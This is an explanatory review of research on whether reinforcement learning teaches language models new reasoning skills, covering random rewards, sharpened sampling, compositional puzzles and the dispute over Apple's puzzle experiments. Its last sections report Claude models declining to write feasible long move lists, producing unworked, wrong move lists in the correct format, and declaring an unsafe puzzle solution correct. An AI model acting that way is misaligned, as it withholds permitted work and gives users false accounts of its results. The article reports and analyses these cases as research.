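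In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither clipping nor memorisation fully explains the gains from random rewards. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping off. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Without clipping, that model's MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and the score fell sharply.

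The paper suggests that strong models benefit because most of their rollouts are already correct, so random rewards misdirect the training less. That could explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but it doesn't explain why those models improve, because in the paper's own mathematical model the average push towards correct rollouts is zero, however strong the language model is.

An experiment from October 2026 gives further reason to doubt that random rewards help only when a model has memorised the training problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports random-reward training on "questions" made of random tokens, which have no right answer to remember. When an instruction to solve a maths problem surrounded the random tokens, one OLMo 2 checkpoint's score on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the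 effect isn't peculiar to Qwen, though it depends heavily on the model and the set-up. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, still treats the cause as an open question.

### Sampling from a sharper distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, the Harvard researchers Karan and Du (2025) went further and did no training. They started from the idea that RL sharpens the base model's distribution, making likely answers even likelier. If so, it should be possible to sharpen the distribution directly. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α, which they set to 4, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

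Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first leads to one solution, which has a probability of 40%. The second leads to three solutions, each with a probability of 20%, so ordinary sampling begins the second way 60% of the time. Raising the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power gives the first way a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the second a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048. Sampling in proportion to these weights begins the first way 84% of the time.

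Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect here. It sharpens each token's probabilities separately, so the first step depends only on 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, and the model chooses the second way 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers favours openings that lead to one highly probable solution over those that lead to many less probable ones.

Nobody can list all possible answers to compute their weights. Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when one can only compare the relative weights of two candidates:

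1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm compares the new text x′ with the old text x and accepts the new one with probability

   min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)])

   where q is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other. This factor corrects for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others.
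4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The algorithm never checks whether the answer is right. Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO training on mathematics problems. All scores are percentages for a single final answer. HumanEval contains programming problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
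|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Sharpened whole answers | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the Qwen model on MATH500, sharpening gave 87% of GRPO's gain. Low temperature alone gave two thirds of it and brought the model close to the roughly 71% that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards. The set-ups differ, but a study that credits RL with such a gain should at least rule out that a change of temperature would produce it too. Sharpening's large wins over GRPO with Phi, a small Microsoft model, are weaker evidence because the GRPO training was a poor example of RL. It barely improved Phi's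 mathematics and damaged its programming.

Sharpening also avoided the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues had found after RL. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than one and matched the base model's at large k.

The method uses more inference compute because it generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where T is the length of the answer in tokens, B is the number of tokens per block, and N is the number of rewriting attempts per block. It generated 8.84 times as many tokens for answers averaging 679 tokens, and at the same settings would generate more than 100 times as many for an answer of 8,192 tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reported similar accuracy from a different algorithm that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

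Sampling with less compute doesn't solve the more basic problem that the likeliest answer may be wrong. If a correct solution has a probability of 1% and a wrong one 10%, raising both to the fourth power changes the odds against the correct one from 10 to 1 to 10,000 to 1. This effect should be worst on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% on the AIME problems of 2022 to 2024 with both sharpening and ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8% with sharpening and 13.3% when it simply chose the likeliest token each time. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% with sharpening.

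### Weights that move in nearly straight lines

A third line of evidence comes from how a model's weights, which make up most of its parameters, change during RL. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved copies of models during training and fitted a straight line to each weight's path. Across 12 RL set-ups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median R², the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for, was between 0.73 and 0.87. The probabilities of individual tokens followed similarly straight paths on a logarithmic scale, and words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely.

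The median was only 0.43 for supervised training, in which a model imitates written solutions. The comparison with RL is rough, because the supervised run listed in the paper's results used a different model and a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of the RL runs.

Because the paths are straight, the researchers could extend the line to predict a later model without training it. When they alternated 20 real training steps with 100 predicted ones, the model passed 38% on the 2024 AIME after 180 real steps, while ordinary RL needed 1,100. Performance fell when they extended the line too far without further training.

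Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise. A single reward for a whole answer gives little information about any one token, so rare patterns average out and the updates keep reinforcing the most frequent successful ones. They read this as support for elicitation, because RL seems to amplify directions set early in training rather than keep searching for new behaviour.

The measurements support the first half of that reading better than the second. A straight path doesn't show that the trained model can do only what the starting model could. Steady changes in the weights could make each step of a long task more reliable, which would let the trained model complete tasks that the starting model would almost never complete. The theoretical argument also takes its fixed direction from the starting model's successful answers, so that direction doesn't exist for a task with no such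 answers. Wang and colleagues expect the path to bend when the training problems change during training, and note that their assumptions may fail in very long runs.

### What the substitutes leave out

There is a strong case that RL draws out abilities that small open models already have when they are tested on familiar benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve about half of MATH500 before RL, and using a fixed opening sentence or a lower temperature produced much of the same improvement as RL. A higher score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that RL has taught a model new reasoning.

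However, random rewards and sharpening depend on which answers the model is already likely to give, whereas a true reward can reinforce an unlikely one. When a correct rollout is rare, GRPO with a true reward reinforces it strongly. Random rewards would be as likely to discourage it as to reinforce it, and sharpening would usually make it rarer. This may be why true rewards did better on the 2025 AIME and on newly generated arithmetic.

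The length of training matters too. Shao and colleagues trained for a small fraction of the steps in R1-Zero's run, and they limit their hypothesis about latent abilities to the amount of compute used in open-source projects. Over a longer run, a model that has become reliable at easier problems might begin to solve ones it had always failed, and a true reward could then reinforce those successes. To test that, researchers need tasks that the base model never solves, and MATH500 has too few.

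## Controlled tests of whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills

Researchers can't easily tell from a familiar benchmark whether reinforcement learning taught a model a new skill or elicited one it already had, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining. Several groups have therefore invented their own tasks, such as functions with meaningless names and puzzles in a made-up programming language. The researchers can teach a model the basic operations, withhold everything else, and generate as many problems as they need at each level of difficulty.

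The groups define a new skill differently. Some require only that the model now solves problems it almost never solved before. Others look for a method absent from its training, or the ability to combine familiar operations in ways it has not practised.

### Rewarding compositions of known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that transform a string of characters and gave them names that don't reveal what they do. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated characters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts brackets around each character. The composition func_15(func_16("aab")) therefore gives «a»«b». In the opposite order, the brackets separate the repeated letters before func_16 can remove one, giving «a»«a»«b». A model has to remember both functions and apply them in the right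 order.

In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct computed the outputs of single functions, with their definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and trained the model to imitate the responses, so that it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the names, and RL rewarded the model for a correct final string. Some RL runs used single functions and others used pairs. The test problems used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but that did not appear in RL.

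For comparison, the group also tried rejection fine-tuning on pairs. In this supervised method, a model repeatedly generates answers and is trained on the correct ones. The table shows percent accuracy on the test problems.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
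| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL that included compositions of two functions also raised accuracy on compositions of four from 1% to about 15%. On compositions of five, the trained model's lead over its starting version grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues had instead found that base models caught up with RL-trained models as attempts increased. The starting model also caught up here on single functions and pairs, which it could already solve given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies mostly tested RL on easier problems like these, where a model has little need for a new skill.

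The ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by imitation solved about 17% of three-number problems. It solved 35% after RL on string compositions, with no RL on Countdown, but only about 20% after RL on single string functions. A model trained on string compositions without the Countdown basics failed completely.

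These results support the view that RL can teach a general way of combining known operations. Whether this ability was new to the model is less clear, because Llama's pretraining data must have included a great deal of code with nested functions. The first stage of training, which contained only single functions, may also have taught the model to stop after one. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's failures came from ignoring the composition, an error that disappeared after RL on pairs of functions. But if RL had only corrected this tendency, training the model to imitate correct answers to pairs should have corrected it too, and that hardly helped.

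### How much sharper steps can explain

A model may start to solve long problems merely by making fewer mistakes at each step, because success rates multiply across steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a five-step problem. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time and errors are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. If RL raises the success rate at each step to 70%, the chance of solving the problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

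With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would solve such a problem 92% of the time, but it would solve a ten-step problem only 0.6% of the time. The trained model would almost always solve both. Better single steps can therefore produce a wide gap between the two models at large k, even if RL has taught the model nothing about combining steps.

Wang and colleagues used RL to train models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on the longer problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues count this result as a new capability because they define capability by which problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts. A reader who thinks a new capability requires a new method could accept the same measurements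 and call the result elicitation.

Greater accuracy on individual steps does not explain the string experiment, however. After RL on single functions, the model was right about 90% of the time on one function. If errors had been independent, it would have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no triples. The unusual strings that one function passes to the next could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it, because the shortfall is so large and so many responses ignored the second function.

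*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compares the two kinds of training more directly. It used operations on data structures, which are ways of organising data in a computer. A single-operation task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. Starting from that result, a composed task might ask it to delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The reward depended only on the final answer.

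Models trained on composed tasks improved on both composed tasks and single operations, while models trained on single operations improved on those but gained little on composed tasks. The difference was small when the task repeated one operation, larger when it mixed insertions with deletions, and largest when the model had to work out several branches and merge their results. In the branching task, the model performed the single operations almost perfectly even before RL, but after training on them, its accuracy on the composed version still fell to near zero as the problems got larger. A small test in which models had to call several software tools showed the same pattern.

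He and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on how often a composed task fails:

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations as they occur in training, and C is a factor that grows with the number of steps and with how often the composed task produces situations that are rare in training. When the composed task produces the same mix of situations as training, C equals the number of steps, so an error rate of 1% allows a failure rate of up to 20% over 20 steps. When the mix differs, the failure rate can be much higher. For example, a model could always fail in a situation that makes up one in a thousand training examples, which would raise its average error by only 0.1 percentage points, but a composed task might produce that situation every time. The problem mostly disappears when inferring skill at single operations from success on the composed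 task, because the first step is itself a single operation, and a model that usually completes the task must usually get that step right.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps, but each composed problem contains several operations, so the models trained on composed tasks also had more practice at the operations themselves. This weakens the comparison, but the extra practice can't explain the result on the branching task, where the models needed no more practice at the operations. RL seems to have taught them to keep track of intermediate results and combine them on that task. Performance improved only modestly when He and colleagues tested the models on tasks that needed operations outside the training set.

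This seems to conflict with the algebra experiment, where training on single operations was enough to improve results on longer problems. The models' skill before training may explain the difference. Sharpening helps most when a model often gets single steps wrong, and can do little when those steps are already reliable and the difficulty is in connecting them.

### Whether composition needs a first example

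*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, June 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about RL. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with the remainders after division by 11, and replaced the numbers with scrambled labels so that the model could not rely on ordinary arithmetic. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to apply. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type, or backwards, which suits the second.

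Before RL, the model imitated 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. Depending on the run, the solutions used forward working, backward working or a mixture. RL then used problems with six to nine steps, and the table gives the percentage accuracy on problems of that length.

| Method in the worked solutions | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
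| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

The model that started with both methods quickly learned which one to use for each type of problem. The model that started with only backward working improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on finding unknown starting numbers, but stayed at about 12% on problems that called for forward working. RL did not produce the missing method in any of these runs. Its effect on the choice of method was elicitation, but it also improved how well the models carried the method out.

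The researchers then linked several problems so that each answer became part of the next question, and applied RL to chains of three to five. Accuracy rose substantially if the earlier worked solutions had included chains of two, but not at all if they had included only separate problems, even though the model could solve each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL extends composition but does not teach it from scratch, and acknowledge that this is in tension with the string experiment.

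The two studies may differ mainly in where RL began. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for solving pairs, the shortest possible compositions, and it could already solve many of these given enough attempts. The arithmetic model started RL on chains of at least three, with eight attempts at each. If all eight fail, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The worked chains of two may therefore have helped the model reach a first success, which RL on chains of two could also have done. The arithmetic model was also much smaller, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

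### Problems with no successes at all

If the model never succeeds, a pass-or-fail reward gives RL no starting point, but a more generous reward may provide one. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which each robot carries a strip of coloured tape and the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the colours. The group invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so a model could not have seen solutions in that language during pretraining.

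In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept tapes containing a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its true average success rate was below about 0.023%, at 95% confidence. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only factories that passed every test case, made no progress.

The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, and fully correct factories remained extremely rare. The results were better when they used it only as a warm-up and then switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family. The researchers call this grokking, which means a network's sudden improvement after a long period without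 visible progress.

The success rate can rise suddenly on the chart even if the model doesn't suddenly discover a method. Each training step included 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would supply about four correct ones, and GRPO reinforces rare successes strongly. If the odds of success started at 1 in 1,000 and doubled every 50 steps, the success rate would be only 1.6% after 200 steps, but 50% after 500 and 90% after about 660. The puzzles also differ only in the pattern, so a method that works for one can spread quickly to the rest.

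This is strong evidence that the model learned a new skill, in the sense that it solved problems the starting model practically never solved. It learned without worked solutions, so distillation can't explain the gain. However, the warm-up gave the model more information than the pass-or-fail reward in most RLVR studies, and the warm-up doesn't always work. In a harder family of puzzles, the model still solved none even with partial credit. Practice on other puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they needed related methods. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the target family, while puzzles of similar difficulty about reading colours as numbers did not.

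To see how far such learning carries over, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem involved one complication, such as gravity or a rotating box. The model's success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70% on problems that combined two of these complications. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly.

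A few months earlier, an overlapping team had found that models were much worse at combining skills in mathematics. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train Qwen models on separate skills, then tested them on problems that combined those skills. In one example, the skills were finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, and the test problem asked for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. The trained models improved clearly on harder versions of familiar problems, only to a limited extent on combinations, and little or not at all on problems that needed an unfamiliar approach.

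Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. In a simulation program, the code for gravity and the code for a moving box can often be placed side by side, whereas *OMEGA* deliberately avoided problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. The success with bouncing balls also shows that a model can sometimes combine skills without having been rewarded for combining them. Neither study found much evidence that RL alone produces a new kind of approach, though both trained small models for a limited time.

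### Shortcuts that pretraining did not contain

All of these experiments began with models whose pretraining data the researchers did not control. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) instead trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists an earlier version as *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*.

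The language has 20 symbols and a set of rules for replacing a short string with one symbol, or the reverse. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pretraining used long sequences of such replacements, made one rule at a time. RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right single symbol within 256 tokens. Many problems were too long to solve within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

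The reward did not depend on whether the intermediate steps were valid, so the model could have learned to cheat by using invalid ones. But the group knew every rule, so a program could check each step. During RL, the model increasingly used valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". Later it also learned to apply independent rules in one step. It discovered these shortcuts during training and reused them on other problems.

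The group gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, 16 at each of five levels of difficulty. The model solved none at the two hardest levels. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. This is probably because it imitates every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones. GRPO also makes steps less likely if they are more common in failed attempts at the same problem.

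When Abdulsalam and colleagues made it rarer for one reduction to follow another in the pretraining data, but kept the number of reductions about the same, the model developed far fewer shortcuts during RL. This result fits *Select and Improve*. The model seems to have needed examples of reductions in sequence, though not of the shortcuts themselves.

In a further experiment, the researchers taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time and then applied RL with a limit on response length. At the four levels where ordinary solutions were too long, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. All of the trained model's successes used at least one valid shortcut. One shortcut replaces "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" with X, because the part in brackets is always false. Neither the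 demonstrations nor the RL problems had required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly in seven of the nine test circuits where the researchers looked for it.

These experiments give the clearest evidence that RL can teach a new skill, meaning a method absent from the training examples, at least in the artificial language. Qwen may have seen the laws of logic in pretraining, although the group disguised the gates with unfamiliar symbols. The results are weaker evidence that RL made it possible to solve new problems, because the shortcuts were necessary only under the length limit. Before RL, Qwen solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose ordinary solutions fit within that limit. With a higher limit, it might also have solved many of the longer ones by working through them one gate at a time.

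## Apple's puzzle experiments of June 2025 and the dispute over them

In June 2025, a group at Apple also used puzzles of adjustable size, but to find the point at which fully trained reasoning models stop working. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that the accuracy of every reasoning model they tested fell to zero beyond a certain point. They concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics soon found mistakes in the experiments, including puzzles that have no solution. Most of the measurements hold up without those cases, but they support the conclusion about barriers much less strongly than the press coverage suggested.

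### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Apple group had first tried mathematics benchmarks. On MATH500, reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts solved about as many problems when both could spend the same number of tokens, which is close to what Yue and colleagues had found. On the 2024 AIME the reasoning models were ahead, and on the 2025 AIME they were further ahead. The newer problems might demand more reasoning, or the models might have seen the older ones in training. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 while the models scored lower, which made the group suspect that training data had leaked into the older test. With puzzles, they could set the difficulty themselves and have a simulator check every move. They chose four:

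- In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs, and three people for more.
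- In Blocks World, the player takes apart two stacks of blocks and rebuilds them as one stack in a prescribed order, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

The number of moves needed grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Checker Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and the number of moves in the other two puzzles grows roughly in proportion to n.

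Apple's researchers mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A single illegal move failed the whole attempt. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence, but once scores reached zero, they stayed there as the puzzles grew larger.

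### Where accuracy fell to zero

On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. In one transcript, Claude solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then went over the same solution six more times. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Both kinds of model scored zero on the largest puzzles, although the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at a larger puzzle size.

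In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read the charts in Apple's paper as showing that Claude solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi in under 80% of attempts and almost never solved the eight-disk version. R1 solved the eight-disk version in 18.2% of attempts but failed with nine disks.

The reasoning models' lead on medium-sized puzzles is relevant to the April 2025 dispute. On those puzzles, the non-reasoning models did not catch up when they could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. However, V3 and the ordinary version of Claude are finished chat models, not base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate what RL contributed.

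As puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought. Close to the size at which accuracy collapsed, however, the chains became shorter, even though most of the token budget was unused. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. It surprised Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, who took it as a sign that inference compute stops helping at a certain difficulty.

Apple's researchers got another surprising result when they put pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), the AI researcher Lawrence Chan suggested that the models already knew the algorithm but had trouble carrying it out for hundreds of steps. If so, the test shows a failure in execution and gives no separate evidence of a limit on finding solutions.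 A revised version of the paper adds the same test for Checker Jumping. The pseudocode there tries each legal move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to do most of the work of finding a solution.

The models also went wrong early. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. With twelve disks, a model sometimes failed before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues saw this irregularity as evidence that the models weren't applying one procedure consistently, since a solver that did should get about as far into a large puzzle as into a small one.

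### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known reply was Opus and Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, dated 10 June. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote it with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and listed the model as first author under the name "C. Opus". The paper attributed the collapse to unsolvable puzzles and limits on how much a model can write. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* (2025) presented it as a serious answer to Apple.

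Lawsen later said that he had intended the comment as "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference submissions were often of about the same quality (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*). In November, Shin (2025) was still correcting a write-up for a machine-learning journal club that had taken the comment for genuine Anthropic research.

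Some of the errors are easy to find. The comment assumed that the tokens needed for the Tower of Hanoi grow with the square of the number of moves:

tokens ≈ 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)²

By this formula, seven disks would need about 81,000 tokens, more than Claude's budget of 64,000, yet Claude solved many of the seven-disk puzzles. The comment also put the largest stack that would fit at seven or eight disks, but its formula gives six. In a revised version, Lawsen acknowledged errors, raised the estimate to 12 or 13 disks, and conceded that the collapse comes well before that. Chan, himself a critic of the Apple paper, called the comment sloppy and disputed its claims about the computational difficulty of two of the puzzles.

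Marcus treated the exposure of the joke as a point in Apple's favour, and wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the paper still looked basically correct. But Chan had rerun some of the experiments and, on his own, reached objections similar to two of those in the comment.

### River crossings with no solution

Under the puzzle's rules, at most three pairs can cross with a two-person boat, and at most five with a three-person boat. Any number can cross with a four-person boat. In the first version of the Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and counted every attempt at them as a failure. They later dropped these cases.

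Apple's researchers could drop the larger puzzles without changing their main finding, because the models had already failed on much smaller ones. For example, three pairs can cross a river in a two-person boat in 11 trips, but Claude failed, typically breaking the rules around the fourth trip. Yet it could carry out the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly.

The reason the shorter puzzle was harder is less clear. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models could not memorise them. Chan replied that the puzzle is a classic under other names, such as "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", and that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia. When he used one of the familiar names, the models did much better, and sometimes gave the right final answer after a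 chain of thought that had failed to find it. This looks like recall, and Chan considered it the best argument for the Apple paper's thesis.

He also pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi requires a solver only to repeat a known procedure, whereas River Crossing requires search. In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues answered that there isn't much to search at this size. They have a point, since six people and a boat can be arranged across two banks in only 128 ways, and 44 of those satisfy the safety rule on the banks. A model with 64,000 tokens has room to work through them all.

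One transcript suggests that Claude had trouble applying the rule. In a puzzle with two pairs, it rejected several safe crossings as unsafe, then accepted an unsafe one and declared the puzzle solved. The prompt had included a correct solution to the same puzzle to illustrate the answer format. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but neither an output limit nor an unsolvable puzzle can explain the failure.

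### Room for the answer

The objection about output limits is right for the largest stacks. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and more than 300,000 for 15. As Chan noted, none of the models could have fit a solution for 15 or 20 disks in its output. The revised paper only includes results for up to 12 disks.

A lack of space does not explain Claude's failures at eight disks, where its accuracy had fallen almost to zero. A full list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens, or 4% of the budget. The prompt told the models to write out the complete list for every candidate solution while thinking, which is wasteful, but the budget had room for about 25 copies.

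A model might still decline to write a long list that would fit. When Chan repeated the test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response said the task would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then a wrong list of moves that it hadn't worked out. Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chat application, regularly refused to try. This would explain why the chains of thought became shorter near the collapse, since a model that doesn't attempt the moves has less to write. It might also explain why the position of the first error varied so much in tall stacks, because a list that the model hasn't worked out can go wrong anywhere. The Apple group filtered out responses that ignored the requested format, but a made-up list in the right format would have passed.

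Chan thought this behaviour was a natural result of RL on mathematics and programming problems, where a model would rarely earn a reward by executing code by hand for hundreds of steps. If Chan is right, the collapse may reflect the companies' choice of rewards more than the limits of RL.

His observation begins at nine disks, however, and doesn't account for the failures at eight. Another suspected cause was random sampling, which would produce a slip somewhere in any long list. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. In the Tower of Hanoi it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random sampling was not the main cause. Even without random sampling, a model can have a small chance of error at each step, and how such errors add up over a long task is a separate question.

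### Writing a program instead of the moves

Opus and Lawsen also reported a small test in which they asked models to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Opus and Lawsen acknowledged in a footnote that they ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is easy to believe.

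The comment took the models' success at writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi as proof that their reasoning was intact. It shows that they know the recursive method, which students learn in introductory programming courses and which, as Marcus pointed out, is freely available in code libraries on the web. The Apple group had not denied this, and in one of their tests they put the method in the prompt. A model can easily write the program but fail to carry out the method, because the program is a few lines long whatever the number of disks, while solving the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 correct moves.

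Chan made a more careful argument from the same fact. He wrote that he almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves by hand without an error, and that he would write a script, as the models do. He thinks recognizing that a program is the better tool, and writing it, is a more important kind of intelligence than carrying out every step without error. This seems right for the Tower of Hanoi, since any model with access to a code interpreter can get the answer. His argument is less reassuring for long tasks that no short program can do, where a model has to keep track of the situation itself.

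### The same puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro

In September 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council in Madrid tested two of these objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles, with ten trials for each setting.

To test the Tower of Hanoi without requiring long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks on. It also used fewer tokens per request for the tallest stacks, although no request called for a long answer, so reluctance to write long lists may not fully explain the same pattern in Apple's data. This is good evidence that output limits weren't the main cause of failure, at least for Gemini. It doesn't show why the model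 failed, because the model still had to get the same number of moves right.

The group then had two copies of the model take turns. The pair began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. The same model did better alone, so the set-up of a test can by itself produce failures on easy puzzles.

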